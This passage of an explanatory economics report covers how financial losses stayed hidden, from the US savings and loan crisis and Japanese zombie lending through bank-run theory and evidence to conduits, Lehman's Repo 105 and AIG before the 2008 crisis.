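| Capital (assets minus debts) | 5 | −21 |

The accounts still show $100 million because they record the mortgages at their original value. The loss appears there only gradually, as the lender pays more interest on deposits than it earns on mortgages. If the deposit rate is 12%, the lender pays $11.4 million in the first year and earns $6 million, so its $5 million of capital is gone within a year. At 9%, the capital lasts about two years.

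Unlike a loss from defaults, this one can reverse. If rates return to 6%, the mortgages are worth their full remaining balance again.

### The savings and loans in 1981

American savings and loan associations, also called thrifts, were in this position. They funded long-term, fixed-rate mortgages with deposits that savers could withdraw at short notice. In October 1979 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, committed to reducing inflation, and the interest rate on three-month government debt peaked at 16.3% in May 1981.

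According to *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, a history by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the industry's books still showed $25 billion of capital at the end of that year, and only 112 of 3,751 thrifts were insolvent by that measure. *Looting* (Akerlof and Romer, 1993) estimated that by 1980 the industry's debts exceeded the market value of its assets by more than $100 billion. The economist Edward Kane estimated hidden losses of over $100 billion in 1982, and a former head of the thrifts' regulator later gave Congress a similar figure.

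DeGennaro and Thomson (1992), in *Capital Forbearance and Thrifts*, examined 952 thrifts that did not meet their capital standards at the end of 1979, more than a year before interest rates peaked. They revalued each thrift's mortgages, deposits and other items at market interest rates, much as in the example above. Only 55 were solvent, and together the 952 were $7.4 billion short. Different assumptions about how long the mortgages and deposits would last gave shortfalls from $4.9 billion to $13.8 billion.

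### How the loss stayed off the books

The thrifts' regulator, the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, responded by lowering the capital requirement from 5% of insured deposits to 4% in November 1980 and 3% in January 1982. New thrifts had 20 years to reach the full requirement, so in the first year they needed only a twentieth of it, or 0.15%. An investor who started a thrift with the minimum $2 million could control $1.3 billion of assets by the end of the first year.

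The Bank Board also relaxed the accounting rules. From September 1981, a thrift that sold mortgages at a loss could spread the loss over ten years and count the unrecognised part as an asset.

The most important change concerned goodwill, the amount by which the price of a business exceeds the market value of its assets minus its debts. If a healthy thrift took over the lender in the example for nothing, it would record mortgages of $74 million, deposits of $95 million and goodwill of $21 million. From 1982 it could write off the goodwill over as long as 40 years, at about $0.5 million a year. But homeowners typically repaid their mortgages in about seven years, so the buyer could book the $26 million discount on them as income of $3.7 million a year. Interest on the $21 million shortfall, at 12%, would cost $2.5 million a year. The deal would make the buyer $21 million poorer, but by Akerlof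 and Romer's method it would report an extra profit of about $0.7 million a year for seven years, after subtracting the write-off and the interest.

Goodwill on thrifts' books nearly tripled between June 1982 and December 1983, to $22 billion. By then it made up two-thirds of the capital they reported to the regulator.

These rules also limited the Bank Board, which could not act until a thrift was insolvent under them. At the end of 1984, only 71 thrifts met that condition, but 695 were insolvent when goodwill and similar items were excluded.

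Depositors had little reason to worry because the Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation (FSLIC) guaranteed their money up to a limit, which Congress raised in 1980 from $40,000 to $100,000 an account. Deposit insurance prevents runs, but here it also let insolvent thrifts attract new money by offering higher interest. More than $120 billion flowed into the industry in 1983 and 1984.

Some of the delay was ordinary slowness. The Bank Board paid its examiners an average of $24,775 in 1984, compared with $37,900 at the Federal Reserve, and thrifts regularly hired away the experienced ones. Examination reports sometimes took months to reach the supervisors who had to act on them. Until 1987, examiners could not make a thrift promptly set aside money for expected losses.

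### Gambling for resurrection

An owner whose thrift is already insolvent has nothing left to lose. Suppose the lender in the example raises another $50 million in insured deposits and lends it all to a property developer. There is a one in three chance that it gets back $80 million. Otherwise it gets back $25 million. The average is about $43 million, so no careful lender would make the loan. Leaving out interest, the results are:

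| $ million | Owners | Insurance fund |
|---|---:|---:|
| Close the lender now | 0 | −21 |
| Make the loan and it succeeds | +9 | 0 |
| Make the loan and it fails | 0 | −46 |
| Average result of making the loan | +3 | −31 |

Economists call this gambling for resurrection. The owners gain $3 million on average from a loan that adds about $10 million to the insurance fund's expected loss, and they would gain even more from a larger gamble.

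Laws passed in 1980 and 1982 made such gambles much easier. Thrifts could now lend a developer the full appraised value of a project, and some states let them invest in almost anything. Thrifts' assets grew by 56% between the end of 1982 and the end of 1985, more than twice as fast as those of banks. Home loans and other mortgages fell from 78% of thrifts' assets in 1981 to 56% in 1986. Some of the money went into casinos, ski resorts and windmill farms, but the FDIC considers property development loans the most likely main cause of failures after 1982.

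### Looting

Akerlof and Romer argue that gambling cannot explain how badly many thrifts were run. An owner who hopes a loan will pay off still wants to know who is borrowing, yet some thrifts did not even have borrowers fill in an application.

Their explanation is that the owners were better off if the thrift failed. Let V be the true value of a thrift and M the most its owners can take out, through dividends or private deals. If M is less than V, the owners do best by running the thrift well. If M is greater than V, they do best by borrowing enough to pay themselves M and leaving the government with the debts. They then have no reason to care whether the thrift's loans are good. Inflated goodwill raises M without raising V.

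Property development was well suited to this. A thrift would lend a developer enough to buy land, build, pay himself a fee and cover several years of interest on the loan. Because the thrift was in effect paying itself, the loan could not default in those years, and the thrift could report the interest as profit. At Empire Savings and Loan in Texas, a group of developers and thrift owners sold land back and forth at rising prices to justify high appraisals. Empire eventually paid finder's fees to people who brought in new "developers". Some buildings that Texas thrifts financed were so poor that they were later bulldozed.

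How much of the cost came from looting is uncertain. Closing the thrifts that investigators most suspected of fraud cost about $54 billion, but that figure includes ordinary losses and excludes undetected looting. Between 1983 and 1988, 26.8% of thrifts with shareholders failed, compared with 8.1% of mutual thrifts, which legally belonged to their depositors and were harder to loot. Akerlof and Romer calculate that the total cost would have been just under $60 billion in 1993 dollars, instead of $140 billion, if every thrift had cost as much per dollar of assets as the mutuals. The difference includes losses from gambling as well as looting, and some of it may reflect other differences between the two kinds of thrift.

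### What the delay cost

The Congressional Budget Office studied 1,130 thrifts that the government had closed or rescued since 1980 or expected to deal with in 1991. American Banker's *Budget Office took pains in estimating bailout*, a letter defending the study, gives the results in 1990 dollars. Resolving the thrifts cost $127 billion. Resolving each one when it first became insolvent on its books would have cost $61 billion, so delay added $66 billion. On average, the thrifts had been insolvent for 38 months.

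The CBO's starting point was late, since a thrift could be insolvent at market value long before its books showed this, so the $61 billion includes losses that had built up unseen. DeGennaro and Thomson object that the study adjusted for inflation but not for the interest that money spent earlier would have earned. Counting that interest, at 4% above inflation for 38 months, would reduce the estimated cost of delay to about $58 billion. They also criticise the study for leaving out thrifts that recovered, but the CBO found that including them lowered its estimate by only $1.5 billion.

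Their own calculation avoids both problems. Dealing with their 952 thrifts in 1980 would have cost about $8.4 billion. By July 1992 the government had closed 361 of them as independent institutions, at a cost equivalent to $20.3 billion in 1980 after allowing for interest, more than twice the figure for dealing with all 952 in 1980.

The crisis ultimately cost about $160 billion. A national commission later estimated that closing the insolvent thrifts in early 1983 would have cost only about $25 billion. That is far less than the previous year's shortfall of over $100 billion, partly because interest rates had fallen sharply by early 1983, restoring much of the mortgages' value. The estimate also covers only thrifts that were already insolvent on their books, and assumes that their debts exceeded their assets by 10%.

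Most of the final cost probably came from lending that thrifts did after they were insolvent or close to it. The original mortgage losses should have shrunk as interest rates fell, but by 1987 Bank Board officials blamed virtually all the remaining trouble on bad assets, according to *Thrift Industry* (1987), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors.

The losses did not grow at anything like a steady rate:

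| End of year | Thrifts insolvent on their books | Their assets ($ billion) | Industry's profit or loss that year ($ billion) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1980 | 43 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 1982 | 415 | 220 | −4.1 |
| 1984 | 695 | 360 | 1.0 |
| 1986 | 672 | 343 | 0.1 |
| 1988 | 508 | 297 | −13.4 |

Between 1980 and 1982 the number of insolvent thrifts doubled about every seven months. If that trend had continued, about 4,000 thrifts would have been insolvent by the end of 1984, which is more than existed. Instead the count levelled off, and it was falling when the worst losses appeared. *How Much Did Capital Forbearance Add to the Cost of the S&L Insurance Mess* finds that the cost of delay rose on average between 1985 and 1989, but not every year.

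The first thrift failures happened around the same time because the same rise in interest rates hit the whole industry. Unlike cases in an epidemic, they mostly did not cause one another. Insolvent thrifts did harm others by bidding up deposit rates, but the later losses depended mostly on their owners' decisions, what regulators allowed and property prices in places such as Texas.

### When waiting works

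Forbearance had some logic in 1982, because high interest rates had caused the losses and rates tend to rise and fall. GAO called the decision "not unreasonable" at the time and found mixed results. Of 222 thrifts that were insolvent in December 1982 under ordinary accounting rules, 65 had positive capital by September 1986, 80 were still insolvent, and 77 no longer existed. Only 25 of the 65 had capital above 3% of their assets, even though rates had fallen and the economy had recovered.

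The bet was also less attractive than it looked. DeGennaro and Thomson point out that homeowners can refinance when rates fall, so a thrift gains less from a fall in rates than it loses from an equal rise.

The best argument for waiting is the experience of the mutual savings banks, which held mortgages similar to the thrifts' but were insured by the FDIC. The FDIC also gave many of them time, but it restricted what they could do and did not encourage them to grow out of trouble. It spent about $7 billion on them between 1981 and 1986. They had a quarter of the thrifts' assets, so the same approach might have resolved the thrift crisis for about $28 billion. Waiting for rates to fall therefore cost much less when insolvent lenders could not take new risks with insured money.

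### Why officials waited

Everyone in charge must have known that the industry was in serious trouble. Many officials argued that the losses were only "on paper". Roger Mehle, an assistant Treasury secretary, said thrifts had no serious problem because they received mortgage payments in cash, while most of their expenses were interest credited to savers' accounts and not withdrawn. He was arguing that thrifts could keep operating, but even an insolvent thrift can do that for years if its depositors stay.

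Closing thrifts also required money, and at the end of 1982 FSLIC had $6.3 billion, a quarter of what the commission thought it needed. The Reagan administration opposed spending public money on the problem and did not want to alarm people by closing many thrifts at once. It urged the Bank Board to use methods that would not immediately add to the budget deficit. Keeping the losses off the books also protected the reputations of senior officials.

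GAO describes the early delay as "an explicit choice" by regulators and Congress. In 1984 the Bank Board realised that some fast-growing thrifts were abusing their new powers, but the industry, the administration and influential members of Congress fought its attempts to restrain those thrifts. By 1987 FSLIC was insolvent by an estimated $3 billion to $7 billion, and could not have closed all the failed thrifts even if officials had wanted to. In March 1989, Blum (1989), then acting director of the CBO, told the Senate that about 350 thrifts were still insolvent and that the eventual cost was very uncertain. Congress did not provide substantial public money until that August.

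Better information alone would not have ended this delay. Accurate accounts in 1982 would have made the losses harder to deny, but officials would still have needed the money and political support to deal with them.

### Zombie lending in Japan

Japanese banks suffered heavy losses on loans after share and property prices collapsed in the early 1990s. Many postponed recording those losses by lending more to borrowers who could not repay.

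Suppose a bank has lent ¥10 billion to a builder, who cannot pay this year's ¥300 million of interest. If the bank seizes the builder's property and sells it for ¥4 billion, it has to record a loss of ¥6 billion, which could push its capital below the legal minimum. If it lends the builder another ¥300 million instead, the builder can pay the interest. The bank then reports a loan in good standing and ¥300 million of income, but it has ¥10.3 billion at risk. This practice, called evergreening, makes official figures for bad loans too low.

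Peek and Rosengren (2005), in *Unnatural Selection*, matched listed Japanese companies with the banks that lent to them between 1993 and 1999. They found that companies in poor financial condition were more likely to receive additional credit, although banks normally become more cautious as a borrower weakens.

This could have been an honest attempt to rescue good customers. In *Lending to Unhealthy Firms*, Peek and Chakraborty list other explanations economists have offered, including long-standing ties between companies and their main banks and government pressure to prevent bankruptcies. But *Unnatural Selection* also finds that evergreening was more common at banks whose reported capital was close to the required minimum. Those banks had the most to lose from admitting a bad loan, so this is good evidence that avoiding losses was part of the motive. Ties between banks and companies made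 the problem worse.

Caballero, Hoshi and Kashyap (2008), in *Zombie Lending and Depressed Restructuring in Japan*, estimated how many companies survived this way. They could not see which loans were rescues, so they calculated the least interest each listed company could plausibly have paid on the best terms available. They counted a company as a "zombie" if it paid less than that, since its bank was probably subsidising it. The share of zombies was between 5% and 15% until 1993, and above 25% in every year after 1994. The method can misclassify companies, because an exceptionally safe company might also pay very little interest, and a bank can support a failing one without cutting its rate.

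Zombie companies also hurt healthy ones. They kept workers and customers they would otherwise have lost. This held down the prices their competitors could charge and pushed up the wages those competitors had to pay. Caballero and colleagues found that industries with more zombies created fewer jobs and had lower productivity. As the share of zombies in an industry rose, its healthy companies invested less and hired more slowly.

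## Why depositors run all at once

The thrifts' depositors mostly left their money in for years because the government insured it. Uninsured depositors can close a bank within days, and in theory they can ruin one that has made no bad loans. The standard model of this is Diamond and Dybvig's *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (1983), and Diamond's *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (2007) gives a numerical version.

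### A hundred depositors

In Diamond's example, 100 people each have $1 to invest. The only investment available turns $1 into $2 if held until the second date, but returns only the $1 if cashed out at the first. Twenty-five of them will need their money at the first date, but nobody knows in advance which ones.

If they invest separately, the unlucky 25 get $1 and the rest get $2. A bank can instead pool the money and promise $1.28 to anyone who withdraws early and about $1.81 to anyone who waits. The average payment is slightly lower ($1.68 instead of $1.75), but a cautious person would prefer the bank's offer because it pays more when they need money urgently.

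If only those 25 people withdraw early, the bank has to cash in $32 of its investments. The other $68 doubles to $136, which gives the remaining 75 people $1.81 each. They could have taken $1.28 early, so they are right to wait.

The payment for waiting depends on how many other people withdraw:

| People who withdraw early | Left for each person who waits |
|---:|---:|
| 25 | $1.81 |
| 40 | $1.63 |
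| 56 | $1.29 |
| 57 | $1.26 |
| 70 | $0.69 |
| 79 or more | nothing |

Anyone who expects more than 56 people to withdraw does better by withdrawing too. If all 100 try, the bank runs out of money after paying 78 of them in full. Joining the queue then gives a person a 78% chance of $1.28, while waiting gives them nothing. Running is therefore rational when others run, even though almost everyone would be better off if nobody did.

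The thrifts had lost money before any depositor thought of withdrawing. Here the investments are sound, and the run itself causes the loss by forcing the bank to liquidate them early.

The bank could rule out runs by promising only $1 to people who withdraw early, but then depositors would do no better than they could on their own. Diamond and Dybvig point out that any company with short-term debts and hard-to-sell assets has the same weakness. The runs of 2007 and 2008 were mostly on this kind of borrowing.

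### Two ways to stop a run

The bank could announce that it will pay the first 25 people and then stop withdrawals until the second date. The other 75 would be sure of their $1.81, so they would have no reason to run. This works perfectly only if the bank knows how many people will need money early. If 30 do, five of them will get nothing until the second date.

Deposit insurance avoids that problem. If the government guarantees both payments, nobody has to worry about what other depositors will do. Private insurers might run out of money, but a government can raise taxes. As long as people believe the guarantee and the number who need money early is predictable, nobody runs and the government never has to pay.

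But the investments in this model carry no risk. Diamond and Dybvig warned that if managers could choose riskier ones, deposit insurance might influence their choice and would probably have to come with regulation. Soon afterward, insurance encouraged weakly regulated thrifts to take more risk.

### One threshold

Diamond and Dybvig's model has two possible outcomes and cannot predict which one will happen. They suggest that a bad earnings report, a run at another bank, "or even sunspots" could start a run, so the model gives regulators little to watch for.

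In *Demand-Deposit Contracts and the Probability of Bank Runs*, Goldstein and Pauzner showed how to predict whether depositors will run, using global games, a technique that Carlsson and van Damme developed and Morris and Shin extended. Their model gives each depositor a slightly different private estimate of the bank's condition, instead of assuming that all depositors have the same information.

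A simpler example than theirs shows how this works. Suppose each depositor can either withdraw $100 today or wait and get $110 if the bank survives and $60 if it fails. The bank's strength is the share of depositors who could withdraw without making it fail, and each depositor has a close but imperfect estimate of it.

If the bank is insolvent, it will fail even if everyone stays, so anyone who is sure of this withdraws. A depositor who thinks the bank is barely solvent knows that many others will have slightly lower estimates of its strength and will withdraw. Their withdrawals would be enough to sink such a weak bank, so this depositor withdraws too. That gives people with slightly higher estimates a reason to withdraw, and so on upwards. Anyone who is sure the bank is strong enough to survive even if everybody withdrew will stay, which gives people with slightly lower estimates a reason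 to stay, and so on downwards. The two chains of reasoning meet at a single threshold. Depositors whose estimates fall below it withdraw, and the rest stay.

A depositor whose estimate is exactly at the threshold has no idea whether most other estimates are higher or lower. From this person's point of view, the share of depositors about to leave is equally likely to be anything from zero to 100%. If the bank's strength is 80%, it therefore has an 80% chance of surviving, and the value of waiting is:

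**0.8 × $110 + 0.2 × $60 = $100**

That is the same as withdrawing, so the threshold is 80%. Above it everyone stays and below it everyone leaves, except in a narrow band around the threshold where estimates fall on both sides.

Now suppose the bank's strength starts at 95% and falls by one percentage point a month. For more than a year nobody withdraws. Then everybody does within a month or two, even though the bank is still weakening at the same rate. Anyone who judged the bank by its withdrawals would have seen no sign of trouble until then.

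The threshold depends on what the bank has promised. The threshold would rise to 91% if people who waited got nothing when the bank failed. Goldstein and Pauzner find that a bank also becomes more vulnerable if it promises more to people who withdraw early.

These runs are still panics, because a bank with a strength of 79% would have survived if every depositor had stayed. The bank's weakness determines when the run happens, but people run because they expect others to. A run that follows bad news about a bank can therefore close it even if it could have paid everybody.

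### Common knowledge

A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Published information often isn't common knowledge. Suppose each of Diamond's 100 depositors reads the bank's accounts at home and sees that the bank is in trouble, but assumes that nobody else has read them. Each then expects only the usual 25 withdrawals, so those who can wait leave their money in.

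The next day a newspaper prints the same figures on its front page. The depositors learn nothing new about the bank, but they now know that everyone else has seen the figures. If that makes them expect more than 56 withdrawals, they run.

Diamond argues that when nobody expects a run, starting one requires something that nearly all depositors see and believe others see too. Even a false story can be enough, because people who know it is false may expect others to act on it. Diamond suggests that a bank should have a large lobby so that a queue doesn't stretch into the street, where passers-by might mistake it for a run. Stopping a run is difficult for the same reason, since the bank has to reassure its depositors and convince them that the others feel reassured.

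In Goldstein and Pauzner's model, depositors can all run without a front-page story to prompt them, because each one's own estimate is a good guide to what the others have seen. But the model assumes that everyone checks on the bank at the same time. If most depositors are not paying attention, a bank could fall well below the threshold and stay open until a public event makes them look.

### Were the banks already failing?

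Many economists think runs mostly hit banks that are already insolvent, and so affect when a bank closes more than whether it does. Correia, Luck and Verner (2025) tested this in *Failing Banks* with the balance sheets of about 37,000 American commercial banks, more than 5,000 of which failed. The data run from 1863 to 2024, with a gap in the 1940s and 1950s. The years before 1934 are the most useful for studying runs, because federal deposit insurance did not yet discourage them.

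They predicted failures from a few simple measures, including a bank's profits, its growth and how much it relied on expensive borrowing. Given one bank that failed within a year and one that did not, their model gave the failing bank the higher risk 86% of the time in the early period and 95% since 1959. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The model did almost as well when it used only data from before each prediction.

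Even so, a forecaster could not be confident that a particular bank was about to fail. In the early period, if the model had been set to wrongly flag 10% of the banks that survived, it would have caught 67% of failures. But only about 0.8% of banks failed in a given year. Among 10,000 banks, the model would have correctly flagged about 54 and wrongly flagged about 990, so only one warning in 20 would have been right. Even among the banks that looked worst on both profits and borrowing, most survived. About 27% of them failed within three years, roughly 11 times the average for the early period.

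Runs were common before deposit insurance. Failing banks lost an average of 14% of their deposits between their last accounts and their closure, and a quarter lost more than 20%. But the model predicted failures with large withdrawals just as well as other failures. If runs had often brought down healthy banks at random, those failures should have been harder to predict.

That result counts against the sunspot theory but not against Goldstein and Pauzner, who also expect runs to hit weak banks. To find out whether the failed banks could have survived, Correia and colleagues looked at how much money receivers recovered, which averaged 52% of the assets' book value. They estimate that runs on solvent banks could explain fewer than 8% of failures if closing a bank destroyed no value, and 22% if it destroyed about a fifth of the bank's value.

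The true share is uncertain because nobody can observe what a failed bank would have been worth if it had stayed open. Receivers typically took six years to finish their work and avoided selling assets in a hurry, which makes very large losses from closure less likely. The Great Depression may be a partial exception, since more banks failed from 1930 to 1933 than the model predicted. Panic may have closed some that would otherwise have survived.

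### Runs that banks survived

Studies of bank failures leave out the runs that banks survived. *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026) includes them, identifying 3,984 runs between 1863 and 1934 by using AI language models to search old newspapers. Slightly fewer than half, 1,910, ended in failure, according to a presentation of the results by Correia and colleagues. The true number of runs was probably higher, because newspapers covered large banks more than small ones.

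Whether a bank survived a run depended heavily on its condition. Among the weakest tenth of banks, 59% failed when they suffered a run, while the strongest tenth seldom failed. Strong banks often paid everyone who asked, borrowed from other banks or raised new money from their owners. In 28% of the runs that banks survived, they closed temporarily, much as in Diamond's example.

Runs that start by mistake are the best test of what panic alone can do to a bank. The researchers found 53 runs on national banks that newspapers blamed on false information or confusion. Only about six of them (11%) ended in failure, and the banks that failed turned out to have hidden losses. The sample is small, but it suggests that a false story can start a run, as Diamond argued, and that a sound bank can usually survive one.

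This is a problem for both theories, because in the usual versions of the Diamond-Dybvig and Goldstein-Pauzner models, a run always destroys the bank. The evidence fits better with the idea that depositors often cannot tell good banks from bad ones and run on all of them after bad news. When a run followed runs at other banks in the same city, the bank was less likely to fail, probably because nervous depositors were also running on healthy banks.

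### How much of a run is a surprise

Most depositors seem to have reacted too late. Nearly half of the banks that failed in the early period had a predicted risk of failing within three years that was already above 20% a year before they failed. Their depositors had good reason to care, since they lost an average of 34% of their money when a bank failed. If they had followed the accounts closely, they would have run sooner, and the accounts would not have predicted failure so far in advance.

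The date of a run was much harder to predict than the bank's weakness. Balance sheets alone predict runs less well than they predict failures. Adding falls in the stock market, failures of local businesses and runs at other banks in the same city improves the predictions of runs. This is what we would expect if depositors ignored a bank's condition until public news made them pay attention.

So in most runs that ended in failure, the underlying trouble was foreseeable, though the timing was a surprise. Withdrawals are a poor early warning, especially where deposits are insured. Between 1993 and 2024, failing American banks lost an average of only 2.5% of their deposits just before they closed, and insured deposits typically flowed into failing banks during their last five years. Bad loans rose over the same five years, so a regulator watching loans would have had much more warning than one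 watching for withdrawals.

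## Hidden leverage and losses before the 2008 crisis

The lenders who ran in August 2007 were mostly money market funds, which put savers' cash into short-term debt they expect to be safe. They were worried about subprime mortgages, American home loans to people with poor credit records. Banks had packaged these loans into securities and sold them around the world. Much of the risk was still with the banks, though the sales had led many people to believe that it now lay with a wide range of investors.

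### How a conduit worked

A conduit was a separate company that held long-term assets for a bank without putting them on the bank's balance sheet. Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013), in *Securitization without risk transfer*, studied nearly all of them. Suppose a bank wanted to invest in $10 billion of mortgage securities:

1. The bank set up a conduit, which bought the securities. They typically matured in three to five years and had the top credit rating, AAA.
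2. The conduit paid for them by selling commercial paper, a kind of IOU that usually fell due within 30 days, to money market funds.
3. Whenever paper fell due, the conduit sold new paper to repay it.
4. The bank guaranteed that if nobody bought the new paper, it would pay off the old paper itself.

Structured investment vehicles (SIVs) worked in much the same way, but they also sold longer-term debt that the bank did not guarantee.

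If the bank had held the $10 billion of securities itself, the usual 8% rule would have required $800 million of capital. Because the conduit held them, American regulators required no capital at first and, from 2004, $80 million, a tenth of the usual amount. A 5% loss on the securities would have cost the bank $500 million, more than six times the capital required from 2004.

Regulators allowed this because the most common guarantee officially covered only a shortage of cash. The bank did not have to pay if the conduit's assets were in default. But the contracts defined default by measures that change slowly, such as a downgrade to below investment grade, and half the outstanding paper matured in 28 days or less. Lenders who heard bad news could stop buying, and the bank would have to repay them before the assets officially defaulted.

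Conduits and structured investment vehicles (SIVs) had $1.3 trillion of asset-backed commercial paper outstanding by July 2007, twice as much as in early 2004. Citigroup's conduits were about as large as its regulatory capital, and ABN Amro's were more than twice as large. Sachsen Landesbank, a German state-owned bank, had $12.5 billion of conduit paper and $1.3 billion of capital, so a loss of just over 10% on its conduits would have wiped out its capital.

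On 9 August the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds, saying it could no longer value their American mortgage securities. Within a day, the extra interest that conduits paid on overnight paper rose from 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points. Sachsen could not honour its guarantees and needed a bailout eight days later. By December, outstanding paper had fallen to $833 billion.

The lenders who started the run lost very little. Acharya and colleagues found that 97.5% of them got all their money back by the end of 2008, and that nobody with the most common kind of guarantee lost anything. They estimate that the sponsors, mostly banks, lost $68 billion to $204 billion, and that outside lenders lost $2 billion to $5 billion. They assumed that the assets lost 5% to 15% of their value, because few banks published their actual losses. One that did, State Street, lost about 23%.

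Banks seem to have set up conduits mainly to reduce the capital they had to hold. Conduits earned banks about 0.1% a year on the assets, but would have lost 0.3% a year if banks had been required to hold the full amount of capital. Spain and Portugal required the full amount, and their banks sponsored no conduits.

### Accounting that was legal and disclosed

American accounting officials had noticed the problem years earlier. The energy company Enron, which failed in 2001, had hidden debts in similar vehicles, and in 2003 the body that sets accounting standards told banks to put conduits on their balance sheets. Banks avoided this by paying outsiders to take on a conduit's expected loss, while keeping the risk of any larger loss themselves. Past defaults had been so rare that the expected loss was about 0.1% of the assets, or $10 million for a $10 billion conduit. In July 2004 bank regulators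 made the low capital requirement permanent, and conduits began to grow quickly again.

None of this was secret. Regulators had approved the arrangements, a credit rating agency had published an explanation of how conduits saved capital, and Citigroup and Bank of America described their restructured conduits in their annual filings. But investors seem to have paid little attention. Acharya and colleagues found no clear link between a bank's conduits and its share price from January to July 2007. In the three days around 9 August, however, shares in a bank whose conduits were as large as its equity fell about 1.1 percentage points more than those of a similar bank without conduits.

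### Lehman's Repo 105

In a repurchase agreement, or repo, a firm hands over securities for cash and promises to buy them back a few days later. This is a loan, so the securities stay on the firm's balance sheet and the cash counts as debt. The investment bank Lehman Brothers found that if it handed over at least $105 of securities for every $100 of cash, it could record the deal as a sale instead.

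Suppose a firm has $140 billion of assets and $10 billion of equity, so its leverage is 14. Just before the quarter ends, it "sells" $21 billion of bonds for $20 billion in cash, and records its right to the extra $1 billion as an asset. It uses the cash to repay other debts, so its accounts now show $120 billion of assets and leverage of 12. A week later it borrows $20 billion and buys back the bonds, and its leverage returns to 14.

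The bankruptcy court appointed a lawyer, Anton Valukas, to investigate Lehman's failure. Valukas (2010), in *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner*, gives the effect on net leverage, which leaves out some low-risk assets:

| End of quarter | Repo 105 ($ billion) | Reported net leverage | Net leverage without Repo 105 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| November 2007 | 38.6 | 16.1 | 17.8 |
| February 2008 | 49.1 | 15.4 | 17.3 |
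| May 2008 | 50.4 | 12.1 | 13.9 |

Lehman's auditor normally treated a change of 0.1 in this ratio as large enough to matter to investors. Repo 105 changed the ratio by 17 to 19 times that amount.

Lehman was reducing its leverage over these months by almost as much as it reported, but Repo 105 deals concealed how high its leverage still was. In April 2008 Bart McDade, who soon became Lehman's president, called the deals "another drug we r on". They cost more than ordinary repos, which could have raised the same cash, so Valukas concluded that Lehman used them to make its accounts look better.

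Valukas did not decide whether recording the deals as sales broke the accounting rules. The stronger complaint is that Lehman hid them. Lehman stated in its published accounts that it treated repos as borrowing, and its finance chief told analysts that leverage was falling because Lehman was selling hard-to-sell assets. Regulators, rating agencies and Lehman's own board did not know about Repo 105. This was adversarial delay. An outsider could in principle have found and added up the conduit guarantees, but even a careful reader of Lehman's accounts could not have discovered Repo 105.

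### AIG and the missing total

The insurance company American International Group (AIG) had a different kind of hidden exposure. Its financial products unit sold credit default swaps, contracts that cover a buyer's losses if a security defaults. By the end of 2007, the unit had covered about $500 billion of debt, including nearly $80 billion of securities built from mortgages and other loans, many of them subprime.

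AIG expected to pay out almost nothing on the securities it covered, because other investors would bear the first losses. But many of the contracts required it to hand over cash as collateral if the securities' market prices fell. If AIG had covered $1 billion of securities and their price dropped by 30%, it could owe $300 million in collateral immediately, even if every borrower was still paying. It also owed more if its own credit rating was cut. Goldman Sachs began demanding cash in the summer of 2007. In September 2008 rating agencies downgraded AIG, it could not meet the new demands, and the Federal Reserve agreed to lend it up to $85 billion.

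No regulator had a complete view of these contracts, because they were private deals between two firms, neither of which had to report them to a central register. Suppose ten banks each buy $8 billion of protection from AIG. Each bank's supervisor sees a sensibly insured bank, but none sees that AIG owes $80 billion if the market falls. State regulators watched AIG's insurance subsidiaries, while the Office of Thrift Supervision, successor to the savings and loan regulator, oversaw the parent company because AIG owned a small thrift. Published surveys gave the total size of the swaps market but not who owed what to whom.

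### From "contained" to $4 trillion

In March 2007 the chairman of the Federal Reserve told Congress that the effect of the subprime trouble on the wider economy "seems likely to be contained". Bernanke (2007), in *The economic outlook*, gave reasons for this. Variable-rate subprime loans, where the trouble was, made up less than 10% of mortgages, and most other mortgages were performing well. He also warned that the fall in housing could turn out worse than expected. The estimates of losses then rose for two years:

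| Date | Estimated losses | What the estimate covers |
|---|---:|---|
| July 2007 | $50–100 billion | Subprime credit |
| April 2008 | $945 billion | American loans and securities |
| October 2008 | $1.4 trillion | American loans and securities |
| January 2009 | $2.2 trillion | American loans and securities |
| April 2009 | $2.7 trillion | American loans and securities |
| April 2009 | $4.1 trillion | The same, plus European and Japanese |
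| September 2009 | $3.4 trillion | Worldwide |

Bernanke cited the first figure in testimony reported in CNNMoney's *Bernanke* (2007), and the rest come from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The later estimates cover far more than subprime loans, so it is misleading to say that losses grew fortyfold. The four IMF estimates for American assets are easier to compare, and they nearly tripled in a year.

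Even the April 2008 figure was not quite a forecast, because it relied heavily on the market prices of securities in March. IMF officials said at the press conference that they thought these prices reflected a very extreme scenario (IMF, 2008). Central Banking's *IMF sticks with $1 trillion write-down estimate* reports that the Bank of England's research also suggested losses would be much lower. A sceptic in mid-2008 could reasonably have thought the IMF's number was too high.

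Banks struggled to measure their own losses. In October 2007 Merrill Lynch announced losses of $8 billion on mortgage-related securities, twice what it had forecast two and a half weeks earlier (Tett and Davies, 2007, *What's the damage?*).

Later estimates also rose because the losses themselves were growing. According to Investment Executive, the IMF said it raised its estimate to $2.7 trillion largely because the outlook for economic growth had worsened. Companies and households that could have repaid their debts in 2007 were no longer able to.

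### Gorton's account of unexamined debt

Subprime losses of $100 billion would have been less than half a percent of the roughly $27 trillion of American debt that the IMF examined. The economist Gary Gorton offers an explanation for how such losses could start a panic.

Gorton argues that short-term debt is useful because lenders do not have to investigate it. If a security loses money only after other investors have lost 20%, and nobody expects losses above 5%, studying the mortgages behind it is a waste of time. But when lenders begin to doubt the debt, they need information that nobody has collected, and it is hard to get quickly when one security contains pieces of hundreds of others.

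Gorton compares the panic of 2007 to a food scare. If a small amount of beef is contaminated and nobody knows which packets, people stop buying all beef. The ABX, an index of subprime securities, began trading in 2006. Its falling price in 2007 made it common knowledge that these securities were losing value, but did not show who owned them.

A small doubt about the borrower is enough to stop an overnight loan. Lending $100 million for one night at 5% a year earns about $14,000. If the borrower has a one in 1,000 chance of failing, and the lender would then lose 40% of the loan, the expected loss is $40,000, so the lender does better to keep the cash.

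The IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report, October 2007* (2007) warned that nobody knew how large the losses would be or "when and where they will be revealed". Three months later, the IMF's *GFSR Market Update* (2008) listed "counterparty mistrust" among the reasons banks were still charging each other high interest rates.

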